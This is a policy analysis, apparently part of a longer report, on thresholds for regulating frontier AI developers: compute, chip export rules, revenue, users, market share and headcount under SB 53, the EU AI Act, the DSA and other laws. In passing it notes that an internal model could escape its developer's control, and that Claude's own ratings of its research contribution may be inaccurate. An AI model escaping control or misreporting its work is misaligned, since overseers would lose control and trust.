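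### What US rules require in December 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order, ending its reporting scheme for clusters, and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers. The main American duties on hardware owners therefore come from export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

Until recently these controls had a large gap. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent them in another country. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reported in October that Tencent was renting 100,000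 AI chips in South-East Asia for five years. If those chips were as fast as H100s, together they would match the computing power of the cluster in the 2023 order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closes this gap. Suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres also need a licence if they start providing this service after receiving the chips, and those already providing it have 90 days to get one. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

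"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 16,000 TPP per chip, that is only 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster in the 2023 order. Those chips would take ten years to reach 10^26 operations but could reach 10^24 in 39 days. A threshold this low makes sense for a rule meant to keep computing power from particular countries, but it would cover far too many companies if used to identify frontier developers.

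A recent case shows why the rule does not rely on the customer's name alone. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The British data-centre company Nscale had signed the contract with Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Someone who checked only the customer's address would have found a company in Singapore. Even if B200s were no faster than H100s, ByteDance's access would be more than double the threshold.

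The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance runs one of the best-known such systems, so a data centre operator in Nscale's position may have to find out what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027 and may change the rule.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. For direct sales to China, a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits licensed shipments of a product to half the quantity shipped for use in the United States and requires the Chinese buyer to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

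All these duties depend on where chips go and who uses them. An American company that builds a 100,000-chip cluster in the United States for its own use does not have to report it under the November rule.

### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements rely much more heavily on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre set numerical thresholds. The other four, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, focus on how to check that countries comply, and leave the numbers open. In the table, "controlled" means an activity needs a licence or monitoring. The chip numbers assume 10^15 FLOP/s per H100.

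| Proposal | Training controlled above | Training banned above | Hardware controlled above | Hardware banned above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not set | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 16 H100s | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
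| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| The other four | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |

Two of the proposals would ban training at the same level, but their hardware limits differ tenfold. The largest cluster permitted under Aguirre's limit could reach 10^27 operations in under ten months, while the largest under Miotti and colleagues' limit would take eight years. In practice, Miotti and colleagues' cap on hardware would therefore stop developers long before their cap on training did.

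Scher and colleagues set the threshold as low as 16 H100s because they want to monitor chips well before they can break the agreement. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring of training begins. The low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a forbidden cluster out of many small ones.

Enforcement would be difficult at such low levels. In one analysis of satellite images, a classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also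 say that a country determined to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

Ten thousand hidden H100s could break Scher and colleagues' ban in three days and Al Ramiah and colleagues' in a month, but would need eight years to break the other two. The stricter agreements therefore need a reliable register of chips, rather than depending on finding buildings, so that inspectors know how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a register feasible for new chips, because so few factories make them, but regard chips sold before an agreement as the hardest part of the problem.

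### What cloud companies can know, and what they should not see

Cloud companies can carry out duties that need only billing records, such as reporting chip-hours, even if they don't know what customers do with rented chips. But billing records would not show whether a model could help to design a pathogen, so a law that held the cloud company responsible for the model's dangers would give the duty to the wrong party.

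Customers also object that reporting could expose confidential information. Developers regard their training methods as trade secrets, and hospitals and banks process confidential data on the same clouds. Reports of chip-hours and power use would not reveal any of this, but those figures are sensitive too. A rival who learned that a developer had just used 60 million chip-hours could guess that a new model was coming. This is a good reason to send reports to a regulator in confidence and ask for them only from the largest users, but hardly a reason to abandon reporting.

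### Splitting the work and using ordinary chips

A customer could rent 10,000 chips from each of ten cloud companies, none of which would see a cluster large enough to report. Only a regulator that added up the reports under the customer's ultimate parent could notice the total. No country is known to have such a system for AI. The US export rule addresses one form of splitting by counting "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance work between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would treat them as linked. An operator could still run ten separate sites for the same customer with 700 H100s each, all under the threshold.

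Such splitting is worthwhile only if sites with slow connections between them can train a model together. Chips normally have to exchange so much data that distance is a serious problem, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication. Those methods could also make it practical to use large numbers of consumer graphics cards, which most hardware proposals leave out. Tracking every gaming computer would be intrusive and far too expensive.

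For now, supporters can answer that ordinary hardware is poorly suited to training a frontier model. That answer gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. At the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates, a job that occupies 10,000 H100s for a month would need 1,000 after one year and 100 after two. The hardware would then fit in a shipping container instead of requiring a visible industrial site. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this hundredfold reduction would take between four and five years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* concedes that the case for its proposals would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved enough.

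### When hardware tests work better than developer tests

Cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave own a great deal of compute but are not known for training frontier models. A rule that treated every large owner as a frontier developer would require them to write safety frameworks for models they don't have. Regulators can avoid this by giving owners only the duties that suit them, such as identifying customers, reporting large clusters and protecting their sites.

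Hardware criteria are most useful against developers who want to stay hidden. Laws like California's SB 53 depend on a developer disclosing that it has started a large training run. A laboratory with no revenue might not disclose this, but if it rented 50,000 chips, its cloud company would know. A secret military project has no customers and publishes no accounts, but it still needs chips and electricity. Governments that distrust each other would also find it easier to count chips at an agreed site than to verify statements about research.

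Regulating the owners of chips and data centres also helps across borders. Norway has little authority over a developer in Beijing, but it can make rules for a data centre on its territory. The United States can reach further because its export rules apply to American technology in other countries.

A hardware test adds little for a well-known developer that sells its models openly, since the regulator already knows whom to ask. It also doesn't help much once a dangerous model exists, since someone with a copy may need only a handful of chips to run it, far fewer than even the strictest treaty proposal would control.

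## What speaks for and against revenue, market share and user numbers?

Revenue, market share and user numbers measure how widely a company's AI products are bought and used, whereas training compute and hardware measure what the company puts into AI. Market measures help to identify which companies can afford a compliance department and to estimate how many people a faulty product would reach. They are of little use for assessing a model that nobody outside its developer has used.

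### The investors' case for revenue

The fullest argument for a revenue test comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) advise lawmakers to measure revenue rather than compute or training costs if they want to spare start-ups. Guido Appenzeller invests in AI start-ups for the firm, and Matt Perault heads its AI policy. Andreessen Horowitz would profit if lawmakers took this advice, because a law that exempted companies without large revenue would exempt many in which the firm has a stake.

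Their first argument is that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies built it. If developer B spends $40 million on pretraining and developer A then spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result, A's model might be said to have cost either $10 million or $50 million. Distillation makes the question harder. DeepSeek made one small model by training a version of Meta's Llama on worked solutions written by DeepSeek's own large model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind it at both companies cost nearly $1 billion.

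This is a good argument against cost thresholds but a weaker one against California's SB 53, which counts only the operations the developer itself used.

The second argument is that a company can spend heavily and still be small. As much as 90% of a model's true cost can come before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts, so a start-up that wants to compete may easily exceed a $100 million threshold. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation recorded after SB 53 became law, Appenzeller said that some start-ups had spent that much within their first 12 months. He described a typical AI start-up as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Writing an impact report would slow such a company down considerably.

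High revenue shows that a company can comply, because it can hire lawyers and accountants. It also shows that the company has a product on the market whose effects regulators can examine. Appenzeller and Perault think a Colorado proposal to exempt companies with revenue below $5 million would exempt too few start-ups. They view more favorably a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal and a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill about dominant online companies. When they wrote in May 2025, either figure would have exempted every company that only developed AI, including OpenAI.

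The argument is weakest at its third step. A company can pay its lawyers with money from customers or from investors. A start-up that has just raised $200 million can afford a compliance officer more easily than an older firm that loses money on every sale. Appenzeller and Perault concede part of this when they warn that even substantial revenue may be a misleading measure of what an AI company can spare. Their best evidence, the example of seven people around a table, concerns a shortage of staff and time rather than money.

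They also regard any threshold as second best. Perault said the most common criticism of their article was that lawmakers should pass good laws instead of exempting companies from bad ones. He agreed, and would prefer laws against harmful uses of AI, which small companies would also have to obey.

### How California arrived at $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. It applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to. The bill contained a finding that this threshold covered only "highly resourced developers" that spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

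The revenue test was introduced at a committee hearing on 16 July. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for that hearing, the bill's author agreed to cover only developers that also had more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The committee took the figure from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

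The committee's staff presented the revenue test as a response to Bommasani and colleagues, who had written that training compute was at best a first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. This was an odd response, because a revenue test only removes some developers from the list and involves no closer scrutiny of any of them. The report by Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against measures of company size, which could lead regulators to overlook important developers, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes.

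In September the bill's author raised the threshold to $500 million. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several concessions to the bill's opponents, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the September version also created the lower tier, which imposed basic duties on every developer above 10^26 operations. The table shows how each version would have applied to three developers above the compute threshold.

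| Version of SB 53 | No revenue | $200 million in revenue | $1 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early July 2025 | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| After the July hearing | None | All duties | All duties |
| September 2025, now law | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The fivefold increase helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. The new lower tier mattered more for a laboratory with no revenue, because the July amendments would have let such a laboratory train any model without reporting anything.

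### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group when the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

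OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The European Commission designated two other services on the same day as ChatGPT, Reddit with 57.2 million users and the gaming platform Roblox with 46.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, damage to users' health and interference with elections. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give outside researchers access to data.

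User numbers suit these harms because most of them grow with the number of people exposed. If a service has *N* users and harms each of them with probability *p* in a given month, the expected number of people harmed is

H = N × p.

If two services are equally flawed, a regulator with few staff should examine the one with more users first. Suppose a chatbot gives one user in a million seriously harmful medical advice each month. With 159.1 million users, it would harm about 159 people a month, while with 100,000 users it would harm one person every ten months.

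The formula is much less useful for catastrophic misuse. One person who uses a model to make a biological weapon could kill thousands, however many users the model has. More users mean more potential criminals, but a popular service may also have better safeguards, and a determined group can choose the model with the weakest ones.

A test based on user numbers also depends on how the law defines the service. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the EU's designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), search users are only a portion of ChatGPT's EU audience, since many conversations involve no web search. That matters for mental health, because a lonely teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours without searching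 for anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for making OpenAI assess the chat function too, as a system related to the search engine, but the Commission has not settled the question.

User counts don't cover everyone who uses an AI model. People can download an open model and run it on their own computers, and a developer that sells access to other businesses may not know how many people use those businesses' products. User counts therefore work best for services that people visit directly.

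Criteria based on market size also impose duties late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and these duties will begin more than four years later. Such a delay is regrettable in a law about the effects of mass use, but it would defeat the purpose of a law about dangerous capabilities.

### Gatekeepers and strategic market status

Competition laws for digital markets combine size thresholds with a judgement about a company's market power. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The table gives the figures in these two laws as passed in 2022 and 2024, and those in the Digital Services Act.

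| Law | Size test | What else the regulator considers | AI services covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly EU users | Whether the service is an online platform or a search engine | ChatGPT, as a search engine |
| EU Digital Markets Act | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion; and 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Whether the service is of a listed type; whether the company can rebut the presumption | ChatGPT not designated as of September 2026 |
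| UK digital markets regime | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Whether the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance | AI features within Google's search service |

Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the figures is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but it can contest this, much as a developer can contest the 10^25 presumption in the AI Act. The law's list of covered services does not include generative AI, but it does include search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the August decision makes a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT more plausible, if OpenAI also meets the law's other conditions.

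The UK regime first uses turnover to screen out companies that are too small to matter. The CMA then investigates whether the remaining companies have lasting power over an activity. Heim and Koessler's scheme uses compute as a first filter in the same way, but its second stage tests the model instead of the company's market power.

AI is becoming part of these investigations even where it is not the main subject. In October 2026, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, and the consultation has since closed. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the proposal cites barriers that keep customers from switching. The CMA is also examining how Microsoft bundles its products and the position of rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot. None of this depends on how dangerous Copilot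 is, because a competition authority would have good reason to act if a company dominated office software, even with a mediocre model.

### A share of which market?

To calculate a market share, a regulator first has to decide who competes with whom. If *q* is what a company sells and *Q* is everything sold in the market, the company's share is

s = q / Q.

Market share is a company's volume of business divided by that of the whole market. The company's own accounts show the first figure, but the second depends on where the regulator draws the market's boundary. Suppose that people put 100 questions to search engines, 90 of them to one company, and another 50 to AI assistants run by other companies. The company has 90% of the market for search engines. If assistants belong to the same market, its share is 90/150, or 60%, though nobody has changed their behaviour.

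The CMA is dealing with this problem now. It wants Google to let people choose a search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and in September it added AI assistants to the proposed options (CMA, 2026). It did so because people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of search engines, according to Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome*. The companies affected take views of the boundary that match their commercial interests. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google objects to including the assistants, OpenAI wants broader eligibility, and the search company DuckDuckGo fears that the method for allocating places would favour large AI apps.

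Market share also depends on the unit used to measure it. A developer that gives its model away has no share of revenue, even if half the industry builds on it, but it might have the largest share of downloads.

Once these questions are settled, a high market share is good evidence of market power. It is a flawed measure of danger, however, because it only shows a developer's size relative to its competitors. If twenty developers with equal sales all had models that could help to design a pathogen, each would have 5% of the market. A law that applied from a 25% share would cover none of them, but it would cover the only seller of a harmless product.

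### When revenue comes too late

Revenue has the same timing problem as user numbers, and a rule based on the previous calendar year makes it worse. Appenzeller mentioned a company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million, meaning its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, about 15 months after it began selling. Suppose a frontier developer starts selling in January 2026 and grows at that speed, adding the same amount to its monthly revenue every month. It would earn about $217 million in 2026 and $617 million in 2027. Under SB 53, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028, two years after its first sale and even longer after it trained its model. Under the $100 million threshold of July 2025, it would have become one a year earlier.

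Perault complained that SB 53 would put a company like this, with only tens of employees, in the same category as Google. That is true only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A model that a company uses only internally has no sales or outside users. A developer might use its best model this way for months, to write code or do AI research. The model could still escape the developer's control, or someone could steal it. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. Yet only large frontier developers have to report such risks to the state, normally every three months.

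Supporters of revenue tests can partly answer the internal-use objection by pointing to SB 53, which measures the revenue of the company rather than of the model. A developer that already sells one product is therefore covered for an unreleased one as well. The objection is decisive against a test based on a particular model's users or sales, but it works against a company-wide revenue test only for laboratories that sell very little.

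Appenzeller said that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train what some people would call a frontier model. This is consistent with Clark's 2024 estimate of $104 million for a run of 10^26 operations. Appenzeller was arguing that small teams should be spared paperwork, but his example is also evidence that a team can reach the frontier before it has any customers.

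Revenue thresholds produce stranger results for public and charitable laboratories. A government project is funded from a public budget and may have no revenue. Non-profits normally count donations as revenue, whereas companies do not count money that investors pay for shares. If a charity and a start-up each received $600 million in these ways and trained the same model, the charity might fall into the upper tier while the start-up stayed below it. Legislators could prevent this by defining revenue in the law, or by counting funding as well.

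### Sales that have nothing to do with AI

The opposite error is to include a company because it sells a lot of something else. Bommasani and colleagues warned that measures of company size could cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. If coverage depended on revenue alone, an oil company with a small AI research team would have the same duties as a frontier developer.

South Korea avoids part of this problem by using a separate, much lower threshold for revenue from AI services. That works for a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but less well for one that uses AI to choose advertisements or improve a search engine. Accountants would have to estimate how much of each sale was due to AI, and the company would have an incentive to favor a low estimate.

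The simpler solution is to apply a compute test first, as SB 53 does. If an oil company then trains a frontier model, its oil revenue is a reasonable guide to what it can afford, and the source of that revenue is little reason to exempt it from a safety assessment.

### Revenue as a second test

Defenders of revenue tests can therefore reply to most of these objections by saying that revenue need not decide whether a law applies. It can instead add duties for developers that already meet a compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a similar view when California consulted on its policy report. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues preferred compute thresholds, combined with measures such as exemptions and tiered requirements, to thresholds based on properties of the developer.

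The strength of this reply depends on what the lower tier requires. If every frontier developer must test its models for dangerous abilities and protect them against theft, and large ones must also pay for annual audits and publish long documents, then a revenue test mostly determines who does the paperwork. The reply works for the two-tier design in general, but it is weaker for California's SB 53, which uses revenue to determine who must assess catastrophic risk at all.

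### Do broad rules protect the incumbents?

Appenzeller and Perault predict that the AI market will become more concentrated if start-ups have to bear heavy compliance costs. This is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework, for example, takes about as long to write for a company with few customers as for one with many. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion. Delay may hurt a start-up that is racing its rivals even more than the expense does. Appenzeller also reports that some founders have decided not to expand to Europe for now because its rules are too complicated.

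But neither author offers data on what compliance costs AI developers or how it has affected competition. The start-ups that matter for frontier laws also have unusually large budgets. If a company spends $100 million on a training run, spending $2 million on a framework adds 2% to that cost, which is unlikely to determine which companies succeed. The argument is strong against a law that would require audits and impact assessments from every company with an AI product, but rather weak against basic duties for the few that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

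According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, some venture capitalists worry that even indirect pressure to comply will raise costs for their companies, while others see good governance as a sign that a start-up is ready to grow. Brookings also mentions critics who fear a "regulatory cliff", where the sudden jump in duties encourages companies to stay below a threshold.

Lobbyists for large companies wanted small developers covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members include some of the biggest firms in the industry, urged legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. Their position fits the suspicion that incumbents don't mind rules that also burden their rivals, but they were right about DeepSeek. They were less accurate about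 the bill, complaining in their letter that the September text covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, although it imposed some duties on every frontier developer.

### Do exemptions leave dangerous newcomers unwatched?

A revenue test will not cover a developer until it has customers, but a small team can raise enough money for a frontier training run and may have nobody who works on security. California's legislators knew this, and the July version of SB 53 contained a finding that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

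Nobody knows how often this will happen, and the harm from waiting depends on how much warning the legislature gets. A new law takes months at best, while a start-up can train a model in less time. Incident reports from small developers might give some warning, but they are a poor substitute for an assessment before any incident occurs.

Appenzeller is less worried, because he thinks large models are not clearly more dangerous than small specialised ones. In the conversation with Perault he also argued that models cannot really innovate and that they fail at any complex task, which was debatable in 2025 and is out of date now. His other reason is that people who want to do harm can already download powerful models from abroad. This limits what any American law can achieve, whether it targets large or small developers, so it is not an argument for basing the threshold on revenue.

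Exemptions can also distort competition among developers. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because laboratories might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete. The company also praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". These arguments are consistent only if the smaller companies' models are less capable. A newcomer with an equally capable model and no duty to assess it would have the advantage that Anthropic wanted the law to remove.

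Every year, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department invited comments on them until the end of May 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department can propose criteria based on a model's capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but not to add developers with few resources.

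## Is the number of employees a useful criterion?

None of the laws on frontier developers uses the number of employees as a criterion, but laws in other areas often do, mainly because headcount is easy to check from the payroll and tax records that employers already keep. Officials could also apply the test to a laboratory with no revenue, because a company has employees before it has customers.

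Headcount is also a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can handle. A duty that takes half of one employee's working year uses 5% of staff time at a ten-person firm but only 0.2% at a 250-person firm. Appenzeller's example of a seven-person start-up therefore supports an exemption based on headcount better than it supports the revenue threshold he was arguing for.

### The EU's limits of 250 and 750 employees

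EU law has two categories for companies below the largest size. A European Commission recommendation from 2003 defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and another from 2025 defines "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the first category. The amended AI Act adopts both definitions, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Let *E* be the number of employees, *T* the annual turnover and *B* the balance sheet total, meaning the value of everything the company owns. A company is

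- an SME if *E* < 250 and either *T* ≤ €50 million or *B* ≤ €43 million;
- a small mid-cap if it is not an SME, *E* < 750 and either *T* ≤ €150 million or *B* ≤ €129 million.

The employee count includes the staff of any company that controls the firm or that the firm controls, so a 100-person subsidiary of a large group is not an SME. But a company has to meet only one of the two financial limits. An independent laboratory with 200 employees and no revenue would therefore be an SME even if it owned €1 billion worth of chips.

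The original AI Act made several allowances for SMEs but none for small mid-caps. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending these allowances to small mid-caps as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the extension in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and it has applied since 27 July 2026.

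Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists four kinds of relief that small mid-caps now share with SMEs:

- simplified technical documentation, which the bodies that certify AI systems must accept;
- quality management requirements in proportion to the company's size;
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision;
- lower maximum fines.

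For most violations, the Act caps a large company's fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME or small mid-cap, the cap is the lower of the two. The maximum for a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover has therefore fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

According to the adopted text, companies that outgrow the SME category suddenly face the rules for large enterprises (Council of the EU). The amendment mostly moves this problem from 250 employees to 750, because small mid-caps, the next size category, get much the same relief as SMEs. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the industry group ACT, welcomes the change. ACT's members had called the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, disproportionate for small companies. A separate proposal, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation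 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would extend SME relief to small mid-caps in data protection and several other areas.

The AI Act's compute test for systemic risk still applies, so the 200-person laboratory would have the heavier duties if its model passed 10^25 FLOP.

### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It exempted deployers, meaning businesses that use such systems, from several duties if they had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees. These duties included running a risk management programme and carrying out impact assessments. The exemption applied only if deployers did not train the system on their own data, used it as its developer intended, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer had written. These conditions made sense because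 a small business that uses a product as sold can reasonably rely on the developer's tests.

A later bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. A lender with 240 employees would therefore have been exempt no matter how many loan applications it used software to decide.

The legislature replaced the whole act before it took effect. Governor Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Ogletree reports that the new law no longer requires anyone to run risk management programmes or carry out impact assessments. It requires businesses to tell people before using an automated system,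 and to give them further information if the decision goes against them.

The old exemption therefore disappeared along with the main duties it covered. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the new law has a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer employees, but it advises compliance teams to check this figure against the final bill.

### Employees, researchers and pay

A headcount test could count all employees or only those who do AI research. A legislature could also look at what a company pays its researchers.

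| Quantity | What it measures | Main weakness as a test of who is covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | Capacity for paperwork; how many people a workplace rule protects | Includes cashiers and drivers |
| AI researchers | Human effort that goes into building models | Someone has to decide who counts as a researcher, and AI does part of the work |
| Staff pay as a share of AI research spending | How much the research depends on people rather than computing | Can be the same for a tiny company and a huge one |

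*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to count researchers that leaves out business, marketing and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing AI systems. A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees might therefore have a count of zero. Personnel departments already have most of the data, and outsiders can estimate the numbers from sites such as LinkedIn. Counting would be harder at a company like Google, where an engineer might improve a model that serves both the search engine and outside customers.

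Staff pay registers something that headcount misses, because a few of the best researchers can cost more than a large ordinary department. If a company spends *W* on its researchers' pay, *K* on computing for research and *O* on everything else, the share that goes to staff is

W / (W + K + O).

Chan and colleagues propose tracking the computing share, K / (W + K + O), as a sign of how far AI has taken over research. They warn that this share can also rise when a company trains larger models or chips become more expensive.

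Suppose a laboratory has 60 researchers and spends $60 million on their pay and $540 million on computing. AI then lets it do the same research with 30 people, and it spends the savings on more computing. Staff pay falls from 10% of research spending to 5%, but total spending is still $600 million. A law that applied to developers with at least 50 researchers would no longer cover the laboratory, although its models would be at least as capable as before.

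### Small teams can build strong models

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. The company has stayed close to the frontier since then. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), DeepSeek scored 1,424 in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic, the leader, scored 1,503. Under the usual formula for such scores, this 79-point gap means voters would prefer DeepSeek's answer to Anthropic's about 39% of the time.

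Most leading developers are much larger than DeepSeek was in 2024. But many of their employees sell products, support customers or run data centres, so their size partly reflects their commercial success. Among companies that build frontier models, headcount may be a rough guide to the scale of the business, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular company can build one, because a small team with enough money can rent the chips.

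### AI now does part of the work

AI further weakens the link between staff numbers and output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September, that share had passed 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Daily code contributions per engineer were 8 times their 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times that level in the third.

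These multiples exaggerate the gain in useful work. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March survey of 130 employees in its research teams, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with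 people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records and sorted into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. A model may rate its own contribution inaccurately, so the rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

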